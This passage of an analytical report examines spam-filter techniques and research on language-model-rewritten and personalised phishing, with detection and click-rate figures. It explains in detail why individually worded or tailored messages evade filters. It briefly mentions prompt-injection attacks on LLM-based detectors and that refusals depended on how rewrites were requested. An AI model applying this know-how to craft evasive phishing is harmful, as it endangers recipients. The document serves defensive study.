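An ordinary checksum changes completely if one letter changes, so a spammer could defeat it by putting each recipient's name in the greeting. The DCC's main checksums are "fuzzy", meaning they leave out parts of the message that tend to vary between copies. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions*, they ignore many personalised details and the random text that spammers insert to make copies look different. Rhyolite has had to revise the checksums several times as spam changed. Very short messages have no fuzzy checksum because they contain too little text.

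A match shows only that a message is bulk. Newsletters match too, so each receiving system needs a list of the bulk mail its users have asked for. To illustrate the DCC's effectiveness, Rhyolite says that if 80% of all mail is spam and the DCC identifies 70% of all mail as spam, it detects 88% of spam. This figure should be treated with caution. The 80% is an assumption, and if the true share were 90%, the detection rate would be 78%. Any newsletters among the matches would lower the rate further.

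SpamAssassin adds 1.1 points for a DCC match, but by default only when the count has reached "many", the DCC's label for mail detected in very large numbers. Two similar services, Pyzor and Razor, can add 4.2 points between them. A message that matches all three can therefore reach 5.3 points and count as spam because of its copies alone, even if its wording is innocent.

This method depends on repeated wording. If the design agency sends one text to 10,000 shops, the servers record the same fingerprint 10,000 times. If a language model writes a different pitch for each shop, they may record 10,000 fingerprints once each. Leaving out names and random characters doesn't help when the sentences are different. Graham predicted in 2002 that spammers would respond to checksums with "mad-lib techniques", which fill the blanks of a template with different words. Fuzzy checksums may catch messages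 made from a template, because the text between the blanks stays the same, but they are much less likely to catch messages written separately.

The pitches probably still have a link, a phone number or a sending domain in common, and a filter can count those instead. SpamAssassin gives 2.5 points to a message that links to a domain on Spamhaus's list of spam domains. The list helps only after someone has noticed the domain.

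### Learning from the spam button

Graham proposed that every mail program have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Deleting a message as spam adds its words to the spam counts, while the words in all other mail are added to the counts for wanted mail. The filter can then adapt as spam changes without anyone writing a new rule. Graham wanted each user to have separate counts, partly because a spammer who tested a message on one person's filter would then learn little about anyone else's.

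A personal filter can learn quickly. With Robinson's formula, a new word's spam score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after one report and to 0.88 after three, if the word never appears in wanted mail. In *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, a user of POPFile, an early filter of this kind, reports 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months.

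A large provider can combine reports from many mailboxes, so one person's report can protect others, but some people still have to receive the message first. Suppose, for illustration, that one recipient in 200 reports a campaign and the filter needs nine reports to give a new word a probability of 0.95. About 1,800 people would receive the message before the filter learned the word. That is a tiny part of a mailing to two million people, but a campaign of 1,000 messages would already be over. How long Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo takes to retrain its filter does not appear to be public.

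Individually worded messages also make each spam report less useful. A report on the stock version of the agency's email raises the spam counts for "hurry" and "guaranteed", which other spam is likely to use. A report on the plain version raises the counts for "call" and "Tuesday", which may not appear in the agency's next email but will certainly appear in wanted mail. A filter that learned too much from such reports would produce false positives.

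Filters can also train themselves. Under an older set of defaults, SpamAssassin treated any message that scored below 0.1 as an example of wanted mail, and any above 12 as an example of spam. Self-training saves users the work of sorting. But the filter learns nothing from messages that score in between, and if spam scores low enough, the filter treats it as an example of wanted mail unless somebody corrects the mistake.

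### What neural classifiers add

Counting single words ignores their order and context. In Graham's mail, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96. He expected a filter based on word pairs to give "special offers" 0.99 but "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", 0.1 or less. Word pairs capture a little context, but the number of possible pairs is huge and most are rare.

A neural classifier turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through several layers of calculation to produce a score. During training, a program adjusts the calculation until the scores match the labels on a collection of spam and wanted mail. In a transformer, the type of network used in language models, each word's contribution depends on the words around it. Such a classifier could learn, for instance, that "new", "bank" and "details" are harmless separately but suspicious together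 in a sentence about an invoice.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, built six neural filters of different designs, including a transformer and a small pretrained language model. They used three public collections of email, one of them from 2007. Research filters often depend on such old mail because recent private mail is hard to obtain. Results on these collections are therefore a poor guide to how well a filter handles spam written by current language models.

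Context helps little if the classifier can't recognise the words. Spammers replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, insert invisible characters or misspell words on purpose. A classifier that looks words up in a fixed vocabulary may not find these variants. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small changes to characters cut a classifier's accuracy on one email collection from 99% to 40%.

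Google (2023) described how Gmail deals with this problem. It replaced the part of its spam classifier that turns words into vectors with a new system, RETVec. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, explain how it works:

1. RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes the standard code number of each character as 24 binary digits. This gives 384 digits and works for any alphabet, without a vocabulary.
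2. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters compresses the digits into a vector of 256 numbers.
3. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, together with versions in which they had inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters. The training pulls the vectors of a word and its altered versions together.

RETVec places a misspelt "guaranteed" close to the correct spelling, so the classifier can treat the two alike. Graham's filter could also learn a disguised spelling, which was often stronger evidence of spam than the normal one because it hardly ever appears in wanted mail. But the filter first had to be trained on spam containing each new variant, while RETVec can handle variants it wasn't trained on.

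In the researchers' tests on ordinary text, RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, against 87.1% for the best alternative. Its advantage grew to as much as 15% when one word in five had a typo. The tests used news articles, product and business reviews, and short requests, so they show that RETVec resists misspelling but don't measure how well it catches spam.

The evidence on spam comes from Google, which says that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that false negatives also fell by nearly 18%.

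The 38% can't refer to Gmail's filter as a whole, because a filter that already catches 99.9% of spam has almost no room to improve its detection rate. If the 38% and the 18% describe the same test, the text classifier caught about 32% of the spam before the change and 44% after it. Those rates would be plausible for a difficult set of messages that earlier checks had let through, but Google's announcement does not give the starting rate or say which mail it used.

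RETVec counters spammers who disguise the letters in their stock wording. A language model can write a pitch with normal spelling and no stock wording, which leaves RETVec nothing to repair. The classifier that uses its output then has to recognise the offer from its meaning and context.

### What a 99.9% block rate counts

Google claims a catch rate of more than 99.9% for Gmail, and Hotoğlu and colleagues repeat a reported figure of 99.9% for Yahoo. These rates describe the whole system, including refused connections, sender checks, blocklists and attachment scans, so they do not show how much the text filter would catch alone.

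Even a small percentage of Gmail's traffic is a lot of mail. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If that were exactly 99.9% of the spam it receives, about 10,000 messages would get through each minute, or more than 14 million a day.

The rate also gives every message the same weight. Suppose a provider receives a million copies of the stock sales pitch and 500 individually worded frauds. If its filter blocks every copy of the pitch but misses every fraud, its block rate is 99.95%. The provider could truthfully claim to block more than 99.9% of unwanted mail, even though it missed the messages most likely to cost someone money.

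A filter's published catch rate includes missed messages only if the provider finds out about them. If a machine-written pitch seems so personal that recipients don't report it, the provider may well count it as wanted mail, and the rate will then overstate how much of such mail the filter stops.

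## Why rewritten messages pass text filters

A language model can rewrite a phishing message so that the request and the link stay the same while almost every other word changes. This removes much of the evidence a text filter uses, because the filter learned from the words that surrounded such requests in the past. Several research teams have tried this on working filters, and the share of machine-written messages that passed ranged from under 10% to 99%, largely because the teams tested very different things.

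Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, analysed 200 emails and found that the original phishing relied on expressions such as "royal family" and "large payment". The rewritten versions used "membership", "confirmation" and "account update", which banks and shops also use. A filter that counts words therefore scores the rewrite much closer to legitimate mail.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measured this closeness on a larger collection. The researchers turned each email into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, and calculated how similar the lists were. Machine-written phishing was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. They call this semantic similarity, but the method compares vocabulary. A request for a password means the same thing after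 a rewrite, so a filter that recognised the request would lose less accuracy.

If the model words each copy differently, the messages also escape fingerprinting. The tests below scored messages one at a time, so they don't measure this advantage and may understate how much rewriting helps someone who mails thousands of people.

### Good words, bad spelling and full rewrites

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) described the underlying weakness long before language models could write email. It treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter, and the filter's designer tries to anticipate them. An ordinary classifier is trained on the assumption that future spam will resemble past spam, so its training doesn't account for spammers who change their messages to evade it.

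In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) tested a simple change, adding words common in wanted mail to otherwise unaltered spam. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the previously blocked spam past two statistical filters. If the spammer could first test messages on the filter, 30 words were enough.

Newer classifiers resist this trick better. In a Washington State University poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt tested a small transformer on about 82,000 emails. It detected 99.7% of the unaltered phishing emails. Adding harmless words to the end of a message lowered the rate to 99.0%, and adding them to the beginning lowered it to 95.9%. A full rewrite by a language model lowered it to 88.0%, which means the classifier missed 120 phishing emails in 1,000 instead of 3.

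Misspelling is another old trick with a fairly good remedy. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, used a program that alters characters to disguise phishing emails from a simple classifier. It succeeded in 431 of 443 attempts. When the researchers corrected the spelling and split run-together words, the classifier caught 406 of those 431. This remedy doesn't help against a language model's rewrite, which has no misspellings to correct.

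Swapping suspicious words for milder ones also does little to get spam past a filter. Josten and Weis compiled replacements for more than 750 words typical of spam and applied them to messages that SpamAssassin had caught. Only 6 of 1,457 messages (0.4%) then passed. When the researchers removed most of the headers, none of 189 messages passed. Replacing listed words leaves the sentence structure, the layout and the other words unchanged, and these were evidently enough for the filter to catch the messages.

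### Tests of the text on its own

In the same study, 101 of 137 spam messages (73.7%) passed SpamAssassin after losing most of their headers and being rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sample is small because SpamAssassin missed 1,902 of 2,091 spam messages without those headers, before any rewriting. Josten and Weis tested rewriting only on the messages it still caught, and the model refused to rewrite about a quarter of those.

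Of all the spam sent in the study, rewriting raised the share that passed the filter from 91% to 96% without headers, and from 38% to 43% with them. The 73.7% figure is a fair measure of how easily rewording can change a verdict based on text alone, but a poor estimate of how much more spam would reach an inbox.

Josten and Weis acknowledge that their spam was almost 20 years old, which may explain part of the result. They also used SpamAssassin's default configuration and do not describe training it on their own mail, so the test probably measured its fixed rules more than its statistical component. GPT-4o, a newer model, refused nearly 95% of the same requests. But other researchers obtained rewrites from GPT-4o that year, so it refused only when asked in certain ways.

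Chen, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025, revised 2026) ran a broader test of text filters. They tried ten published phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and machine-written mail, without retraining them. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 is no better than chance.

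Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the machine-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception, an industry detector called Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. The two kinds of mail came from different collections, so Chen and colleagues warn that the drop cannot be attributed to machine authorship alone. Several detectors also scored poorly on human-written phishing, and a score of 0.2 has little room to fall.

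### Tests of whole mail systems

Rewriting leaves the sender, links and headers unchanged, so complete systems that also check these should lose less accuracy than filters that read only the text. Afane and colleagues compared the two using 600 phishing emails from a public collection. GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of each email twice, the second time with more guidance. The researchers ran all three versions through Gmail, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint, and through three standard classifiers trained on similar mail.

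| Filter | Originals missed | First rewrites missed | Second rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (2%) | 41 (7%) | 117 (20%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1%) | 46 (8%) | 95 (16%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4%) | 55 (9%) | 135 (23%) |
| Naive Bayes | 33 (6%) | 82 (14%) | 182 (30%) |
| Support vector machine | 45 (8%) | 67 (11%) | 179 (30%) |
| Logistic regression | 31 (5%) | 85 (14%) | 140 (23%) |

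These percentages differ from the paper's because some of its labels seem to be mixed up. Only one group of 600 messages has different results after rewriting, so that group must be the phishing messages.

Gmail and Proofpoint did better than the bare classifiers, but rewriting still increased their misses at least tenfold. In a second collection, of 400 letters offering large sums of money, Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 after rewriting, and 51 after rewriting with the extra guidance. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24, respectively. The extra guidance made almost no difference in this collection.

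Gmail also put 27 of the 600 legitimate messages (4.5%) in the spam folder, at least 90 times the rate Google has published for its users' wanted mail. The researchers took these messages from old newsletters and online discussions and re-sent them from test accounts, so Gmail was probably filtering on more than the text. If so, the other signals also helped it catch phishing, and a sender with a better account would have got more through.

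Gmail did far worse in a smaller test. Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and sent them to Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. According to Teesside University's summary, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. But Yahoo also blocked 58% to 66% of the legitimate machine-written emails in the test, and Outlook blocked none of them.

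Yahoo's filter stopped about nine in ten phishing emails but also six in ten legitimate ones, so it separated the two only weakly. It may have blocked messages because of the sending account or a style they all shared. The sample was also only 63 messages, so a measured rate of 86% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 93%.

Gmail missed 86% of the phishing in one test and at most 20% in the other, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. A likelier reason is that Afane and colleagues started from phishing that had been public for years. They left its links and sender details unchanged, and Google may already have known them. The 63 emails were new, so they are a better model of a fresh attack, although a test this small gives only a rough estimate of how often one succeeds.

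*Phish-Master* (2025) reports the highest pass rate, with 99 of 100 machine-written phishing emails reaching graduate students of network security. A simple explanation is that the trial assumed the attacker had already taken over an account inside the organisation. The emails therefore came through the university's own mail service, which runs on a business product from the Chinese company Tencent, with valid authentication and apparently from classmates. The trial included no ordinary phishing from the same accounts, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

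The study's other results suggest that it contributed little. In a separate set of 500 test emails, the main reasons for blocking were suspicious IP addresses, suspicious links and faulty headers, none of which concern the body text. The paper also treats a SpamAssassin score above 5 as a pass, although such a score means spam on the filter's own scale. The researchers may have used a service that reverses the scale, but the discrepancy makes their scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

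| Test | What judged the messages | Where the text came from | Machine-written messages | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josten and Weis, headers removed | SpamAssassin, almost on text alone | Spam almost 20 years old | 137 | 74% |
| Josten and Weis, headers kept | SpamAssassin | Spam almost 20 years old | 1,135 | 9% |
| Afane and colleagues | Gmail | Public collection of older phishing | 600, rewritten twice | 7% and 20% |
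| Opara and colleagues | Gmail | New messages | 63 | 86% |
| *Phish-Master* | A university's mail service | New messages from inside accounts | 100 | 99% |

The pass rate was low when messages kept old headers or links and high when those signals were missing, new or genuine. Two of the tests compare the same messages before and after rewriting, and both show that wording alone affects the pass rate. But wording seems to matter most when the filter has few other signals to use, as when a person sends a few new messages from an established mailbox.

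All these figures also describe the systems as they were when tested. The rewriting models date from 2024 or earlier, except possibly in the campus test, and both Gmail and the models have changed since.

### Retraining on machine-written mail

If a filter fails because new mail looks different from its training mail, an obvious remedy is to add the new kind to the training set. Afane and colleagues built a collection of 5,000 emails that included rewritten phishing and retrained their three classifiers on it. The classifiers' accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The support vector machine, which had been among the weakest, reached 94.4%.

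Eskandarian and colleagues separated the effects of training and test mail more carefully. They trained each classifier on human-written phishing, machine-written phishing or both, and then tested it on the same or the other kind. These are the results for ModernBERT, a transformer with 149 million parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 99.2% |
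| Human-written | Machine-written | 87.3% |
| Machine-written | Machine-written | 97.8% |
| Machine-written | Human-written | 94.0% |
| Both | Both | 99.0% |

Training on the combined set recovers almost all of the loss. The researchers also built a much smaller classifier, with 4.5 million parameters, that a mail server could run on ordinary hardware. It reached 97.0% when they trained and tested it on both kinds.

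A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean more phishing gets through. When the small classifier was trained only on human-written phishing, it still caught 98.3% of the machine-written kind. Its accuracy fell to 89.6% because about 18 in every 100 messages it flagged were legitimate. The machine-written collection also included legitimate emails, and the classifier may have treated their polished style as a sign of fraud.

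That would fit Yahoo's treatment of the legitimate messages in the Teesside test. It would also fit a measurement by Chen and colleagues, who scored emails for persuasive techniques such as friendliness and appeals to authority. Among human-written emails, these techniques were clearly stronger in phishing than in legitimate mail. Machine-written emails of both kinds used more of them, and for most combinations of techniques the increase was larger in legitimate mail. As more honest senders use language models, persuasive style will become a weaker sign of phishing.

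Conversely, training only on machine-written samples can make a filter miss human-written phishing. One of the simplest classifiers that Eskandarian and colleagues trained this way caught just 45% of it. *Phish-Master* reports a similar gap for its best detector, a random forest, which was nearly perfect on the study's own machine-written phishing but caught only 12 of 100 phishing emails sent to real companies. Another detector caught 48, but about 70% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the training mail included machine-written phishing, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

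Near-perfect scores in this field deserve some suspicion. Much of the legitimate mail in these experiments comes from Enron, an American energy company whose internal email from around 2001 is public. The phishing comes from other sources and usually from later years. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning what Enron's employees wrote about, which would be useless in anyone else's mailbox. One might expect the 12% result if the classifiers had learned to tell the email collections apart as well as to recognize phishing.

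### A model or style the filter has not seen

A retrained filter stays useful only if it also works on text from models that were not in its training set. Afane and Eskandarian's experiments provide little evidence of this, because they tested rewrites much like those used in training. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues provides more, because they had six language models write phishing by the same procedure and ran the ten detectors on the results. Changing only the model significantly changed every detector's detection rate.

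Two of the detectors came from research on machine-written phishing. T5-Phishing was built specifically to recognise it, and Eskandarian and colleagues cite a success rate of 98.96% from the original study. The stylometric detector of Opara and colleagues analyses writing style using 60 features, such as the number of commands and sentence complexity, and reached 96% accuracy in their own test. This table gives both detectors' correlation scores in the benchmark, with SecureNet's for comparison.

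| Model that wrote the phishing | T5-Phishing | Stylometric detector | SecureNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gemini | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Claude | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama | −0.13 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

T5-Phishing was moderately useful against three of the models and worse than chance against the other three. The stylometric detector was more consistent but weak against all six. Neither came close to the results its developers had reported. Unfamiliar models are not the whole explanation, because the legitimate mail was also new to the detectors and T5-Phishing scored only 0.08 even on human-written phishing. How much of the shortfall came from the models hardly matters to a mail provider, because its users' mail will also differ from any research collection.

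The results for DeepSeek show that a detection rate alone can be a poor measure of a detector. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by that model, while the stylometric detector caught 87.8%, yet both had a correlation score of about 0.20. The stylometric detector must have raised many false alarms, and SecureNet few.

Changing the method of rewriting can matter as much as changing the model. Chen and colleagues took 1,600 phishing messages and compared versions that mainly replaced words with synonyms against versions that a language model had rewritten more freely. The detector SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the free rewrites, while ScamLLM fell from 0.57 to 0.01. These results agree with the earlier finding that word substitution hardly affects a filter while a full rewrite does. Freer rewriting is not always harder to catch, though, since SpamAssassin's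 score rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

Open requests to log in or submit information were 31 to 39 percentage points less common in the messages that SecureNet and the best industry detector missed than in the messages they caught. The senders still wanted the same thing but asked for it less directly. Chen and colleagues conclude that filters should try to model a message's intent and the action it requests instead of its wording. This is harder than adding samples, because a sentence that asks a customer to review an account may be phishing or a real notice from a bank.

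Language models can judge a message's intent better than a word count can, but rewriting affects them too. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 as detectors and reports accuracy of up to 95%. Attacks succeeded 10% to 40% of the time, using refined wording, translation into other languages or text inside the email that the model takes as an instruction.

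## Tailoring a message to one recipient

Tailoring a phishing message means changing the reason it gives for its request as well as the wording. A lecturer, for example, might get an invitation to speak about her own research instead of a warning about her mailbox. Fraudsters did this long before language models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which details from recipients' social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. The work was slow because someone had to research each victim and write each message, but language models can now do both for a few cents.

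### From public facts to a message

The software first searches the web for a person's name or email address and saves the pages it finds. A language model then condenses the facts about that person into a short profile, which might list a job, an employer, research interests and recent projects. Finally, a model writes a message about something in the profile, under the name of a sender who could plausibly get in touch about it.

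Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, rated 88% of their software's profiles of participants as accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little or no useful information, and 4% described someone else. Profiling was somewhat easier because the participants had told the researchers their affiliation and field.

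Models also introduce errors when they write the email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues built profiles from Instagram posts, and these typically contained eight or nine names of people, places and organisations. The emails written from these profiles contained between 17 and 50, most of which the models had invented. Only one or two details came from the person's own posts.

Even one or two real details can make a message harder for a text filter to catch. Messages about different conferences, projects and hobbies have little text in common for fingerprinting to match, and their vocabulary comes from the recipient's life, not from old phishing messages. Graham's filter let one spam message through because it happened to match his interests, and tailoring produces such matches deliberately. A filter can still compare senders and links, because registering a new domain for each recipient costs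 more than generating a new paragraph.

### A field study at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) measured how often people click on personalized phishing emails at work. The researchers emailed 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Web searches turned up public information about 4,010 of them, just over half. The rest could receive only generic messages.

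| Email | Content | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | A password reset for the university's file-sharing service | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, machine-written | An invitation to a survey about internal communication | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Personalised by language models | Mostly academic invitations and requests, using up to five web pages per person | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
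| Personalised by a researcher | Similar topics, after five minutes of reading and two of writing | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for model-personalised emails because the researchers divided those clicks by emails sent, whereas they divided by emails delivered for the other rates. The two generic messages together had a click rate of 3.9%.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, personalisation by language models raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that of generic emails sent to similar people. This difference is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that comparison mixes two groups. Everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while about 85% of those who got a generic one did not. The 1.8 figure uses a check in which the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people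 with public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 led to a click, a rate of 5.9%.

The emails' topics may explain some of the remaining gap. The personalised emails offered opportunities such as conferences and collaborations, while one of the two generic emails closely resembled the university's earlier training messages. Two training campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so employees may have learned to recognise such emails.

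The researcher and the models worked under more similar conditions. Both wrote to people with public information about them, drew on the same kind of web pages and used the same invented senders. The researcher wrote only 99 emails, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10.4%. The team ran small models on its own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial, so stronger models would probably close part of the gap.

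#### Whether filters would have stopped the emails

The university's spam filter had whitelisted the sending server, so the filter could not stop any of these emails. "Delivered" therefore means little more than that the address worked. The click rates measure how employees responded to phishing that had already reached them. To estimate clicks per email sent, an attacker would have to multiply these rates by the share of emails that get past the filter.

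Czybik and colleagues tested the attacks against the university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system, which flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. But they describe the check in a single sentence and give no result for ordinary phishing, so it's hard to tell how much personalisation helped the emails avoid detection.

A real campaign would also leave other evidence. The models chose from a list of just twelve senders for thousands of different emails, and the researchers acknowledge that these names could have served as a reliable signal once someone noticed the pattern. An attacker who wrote to only a few people at each of many organisations would make that pattern much harder to see.

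#### More information, fewer clicks

The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups of similar size by the length of their profiles, and found that emails based on longer profiles were less convincing.

| Profile | Clicked on a personalised email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
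| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues suggest that a model given only a few facts stays close to them, while one given many paraphrases and drifts off the subject. Their measurements support this only weakly. The median share of the profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% in the long-profile group and 18% in the other two.

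People with long profiles may also differ from those with short ones. A well-known academic, for example, probably receives many unsolicited invitations and may have learned to ignore them. People with long profiles were not obviously more careful in general, since both groups clicked on generic emails equally often, but ten clicks in each group are too few to rule this out. Either way, the result counts against the simple advice that the people with the most information online are the most exposed.

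### An experiment with 101 volunteers

In a smaller experiment published in June 2026, Heiding and colleagues found much higher click rates. They tested models from 2024, using GPT-4o to research the participants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails. The participants came from universities and the surrounding areas, and each received a $5 gift card or a donation in their name. They had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would send them phishing emails or track their clicks.

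| Group | Email | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam about a research workshop | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join a research project, with the recipient's name | 54% |
| Full automation | An individual email from software, with no human changes | 54% |
| Human in the loop | An individual email from software, which the researchers could correct | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so these rates amount to 3 clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. The gap between the control group and the others is too large to plausibly be chance. The similar rates for experts and automation are much weaker evidence that the two work equally well, because a group this size can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 60%.

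Unlike the researcher in Braunschweig, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a cross-disciplinary project that would appeal to almost any student or academic. Individual emails from a language model did about as well as this well-aimed group email. The experiment didn't test the model against an expert who had researched each recipient. In Braunschweig, a person did that research and got more than twice as many clicks.

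The experts' result is harder to interpret because the link in 11 of their 24 emails accidentally extended over the last 25 words of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. With groups this small, a few clicks can change the rate substantially.

The participants' explanations suggest that personal detail mattered. About 40% of those in the two automated groups said it made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

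The researchers sent these emails from outside domains to ordinary mailboxes, without the filter exemption the Braunschweig emails had. They report that no filter blocked a machine-written email. Filters blocked some versions of the control email during preparation, so the researchers changed or replaced the text until it got through. The experiment therefore provides no comparison of how often the two kinds of email reach an inbox. About 50 machine-written emails is also a small sample for testing delivery, and some may have gone to the spam folder unnoticed.

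### Why one rate is five times the other

Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of the volunteers and about 10% of the university employees. Chance alone can't explain the difference, because even a true rate of 35% among the volunteers, about the lowest that fits the data, would be more than three times the employees' rate.

The participants' expectations probably explain much of it. The volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails on topics that suited them, so they expected relevant offers from strangers. A week before the first emails went out, the employees had received a phishing warning, training material and instructions not to click on suspicious links, so Czybik and colleagues regard the rates they measured as a lower bound.

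The volunteers were also easier to write for. They were students and researchers, who often look for projects and jobs, and they had told the experimenters their field. The university's employees included administrators and technicians. For each employee, the software started with only an email address, and it used weaker models.

Claims about how many times better personalised phishing is depend just as much on the comparison message. In the experiment with volunteers, automated emails did about four and a half times as well as an adapted spam email. In Braunschweig, they did 1.8 times as well as generic emails designed for that university. A weaker comparison message would have produced a larger multiple even with the same number of clicks on the personalised emails.

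The Braunschweig figures are the better guide to a workplace because the employees had not volunteered and the sample was more than 70 times as large. But they come from one university that trains its staff regularly.

### Which details convince a reader

Neither experiment varied only the amount of detail. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Engineered Persuasion*, which asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written from information the participants supplied. The least detailed emails named only the participant's workplace. The second level added the participant's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project.

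Each extra level made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%. The odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth. Details helped when they fitted the person's role and routine. Wrong or vague details raised suspicion, as did a request through a channel the workplace wouldn't normally use. Long profiles may have worked badly in Braunschweig partly because they give a model more facts to get wrong.

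The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers are a poor guide to how often they would click in a real inbox. But among those who would not open the link, more detailed emails drew fewer reports and more deletions. If people do the same with real mail, filters will have fewer reports of tailored phishing to learn from.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared tailored messages with phishing emails from real attacks. They collected up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 public Instagram profiles and used five language models to write 17,916 emails based on them. Posts beyond about the tenth added little useful information. A panel of three language models scored each email for features such as personalisation, and scored 3,937 reported phishing emails in the same way. The researchers did not send any of the generated emails to the profile owners.

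| Feature | Emails from Instagram data, by model | Reported phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 75% to 92% | 9% |
| Persuasive | 78% to nearly 100% | 33% |
| Credible sender | 57% to 88% | 15% |
| Natural language | Nearly 100% | 51% |

The panel agreed with human reviewers on almost 98% of the labels in a sample of 150 emails, so the scores are probably consistent. But the choice of reported emails makes the comparison less fair than it looks. The researchers selected them as examples of spear phishing, yet the panel found only 9% of them personalised, so most were closer to ordinary phishing. Somebody had also recognised and reported each of them, so the comparison leaves out the attacks that fooled everyone.

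The researchers then asked 70 people to rate a small selection of emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The emails based on Instagram data averaged 2.75 and the reported phishing emails 4.44. Both groups of raters also saw genuine business emails from Enron, which averaged 3.11 in one group and 2.83 in the other. The raters found the tailored phishing no more suspicious than real mail. But they didn't know the people the emails were addressed to, so they could judge only whether a detail sounded personal, whereas the actual recipient would know whether it was true.

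### What a click shows about harm

In both click studies, the link led to a harmless page that explained the research. Nobody had the chance to enter a password or pay an invoice, so the studies measured only the first step of an attack. In a real attack, some people who click will become suspicious when they see the page, and others will have it blocked by their employer's security software. Some filters also open links to check them, so a click may not come from a person.

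Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks lead to a loss, so they used figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of people who click go on to buy, depending on the industry. If phishing worked the same way, 1,000 delivered emails at the Braunschweig click rate would produce about 104 clicks and between one and eight victims. The true share could be well outside the marketing range, since buying a product and giving up a password are different decisions.

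*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis similarly recommends that organisations measure how many people give away their credentials and how many report the message, as well as how many click.

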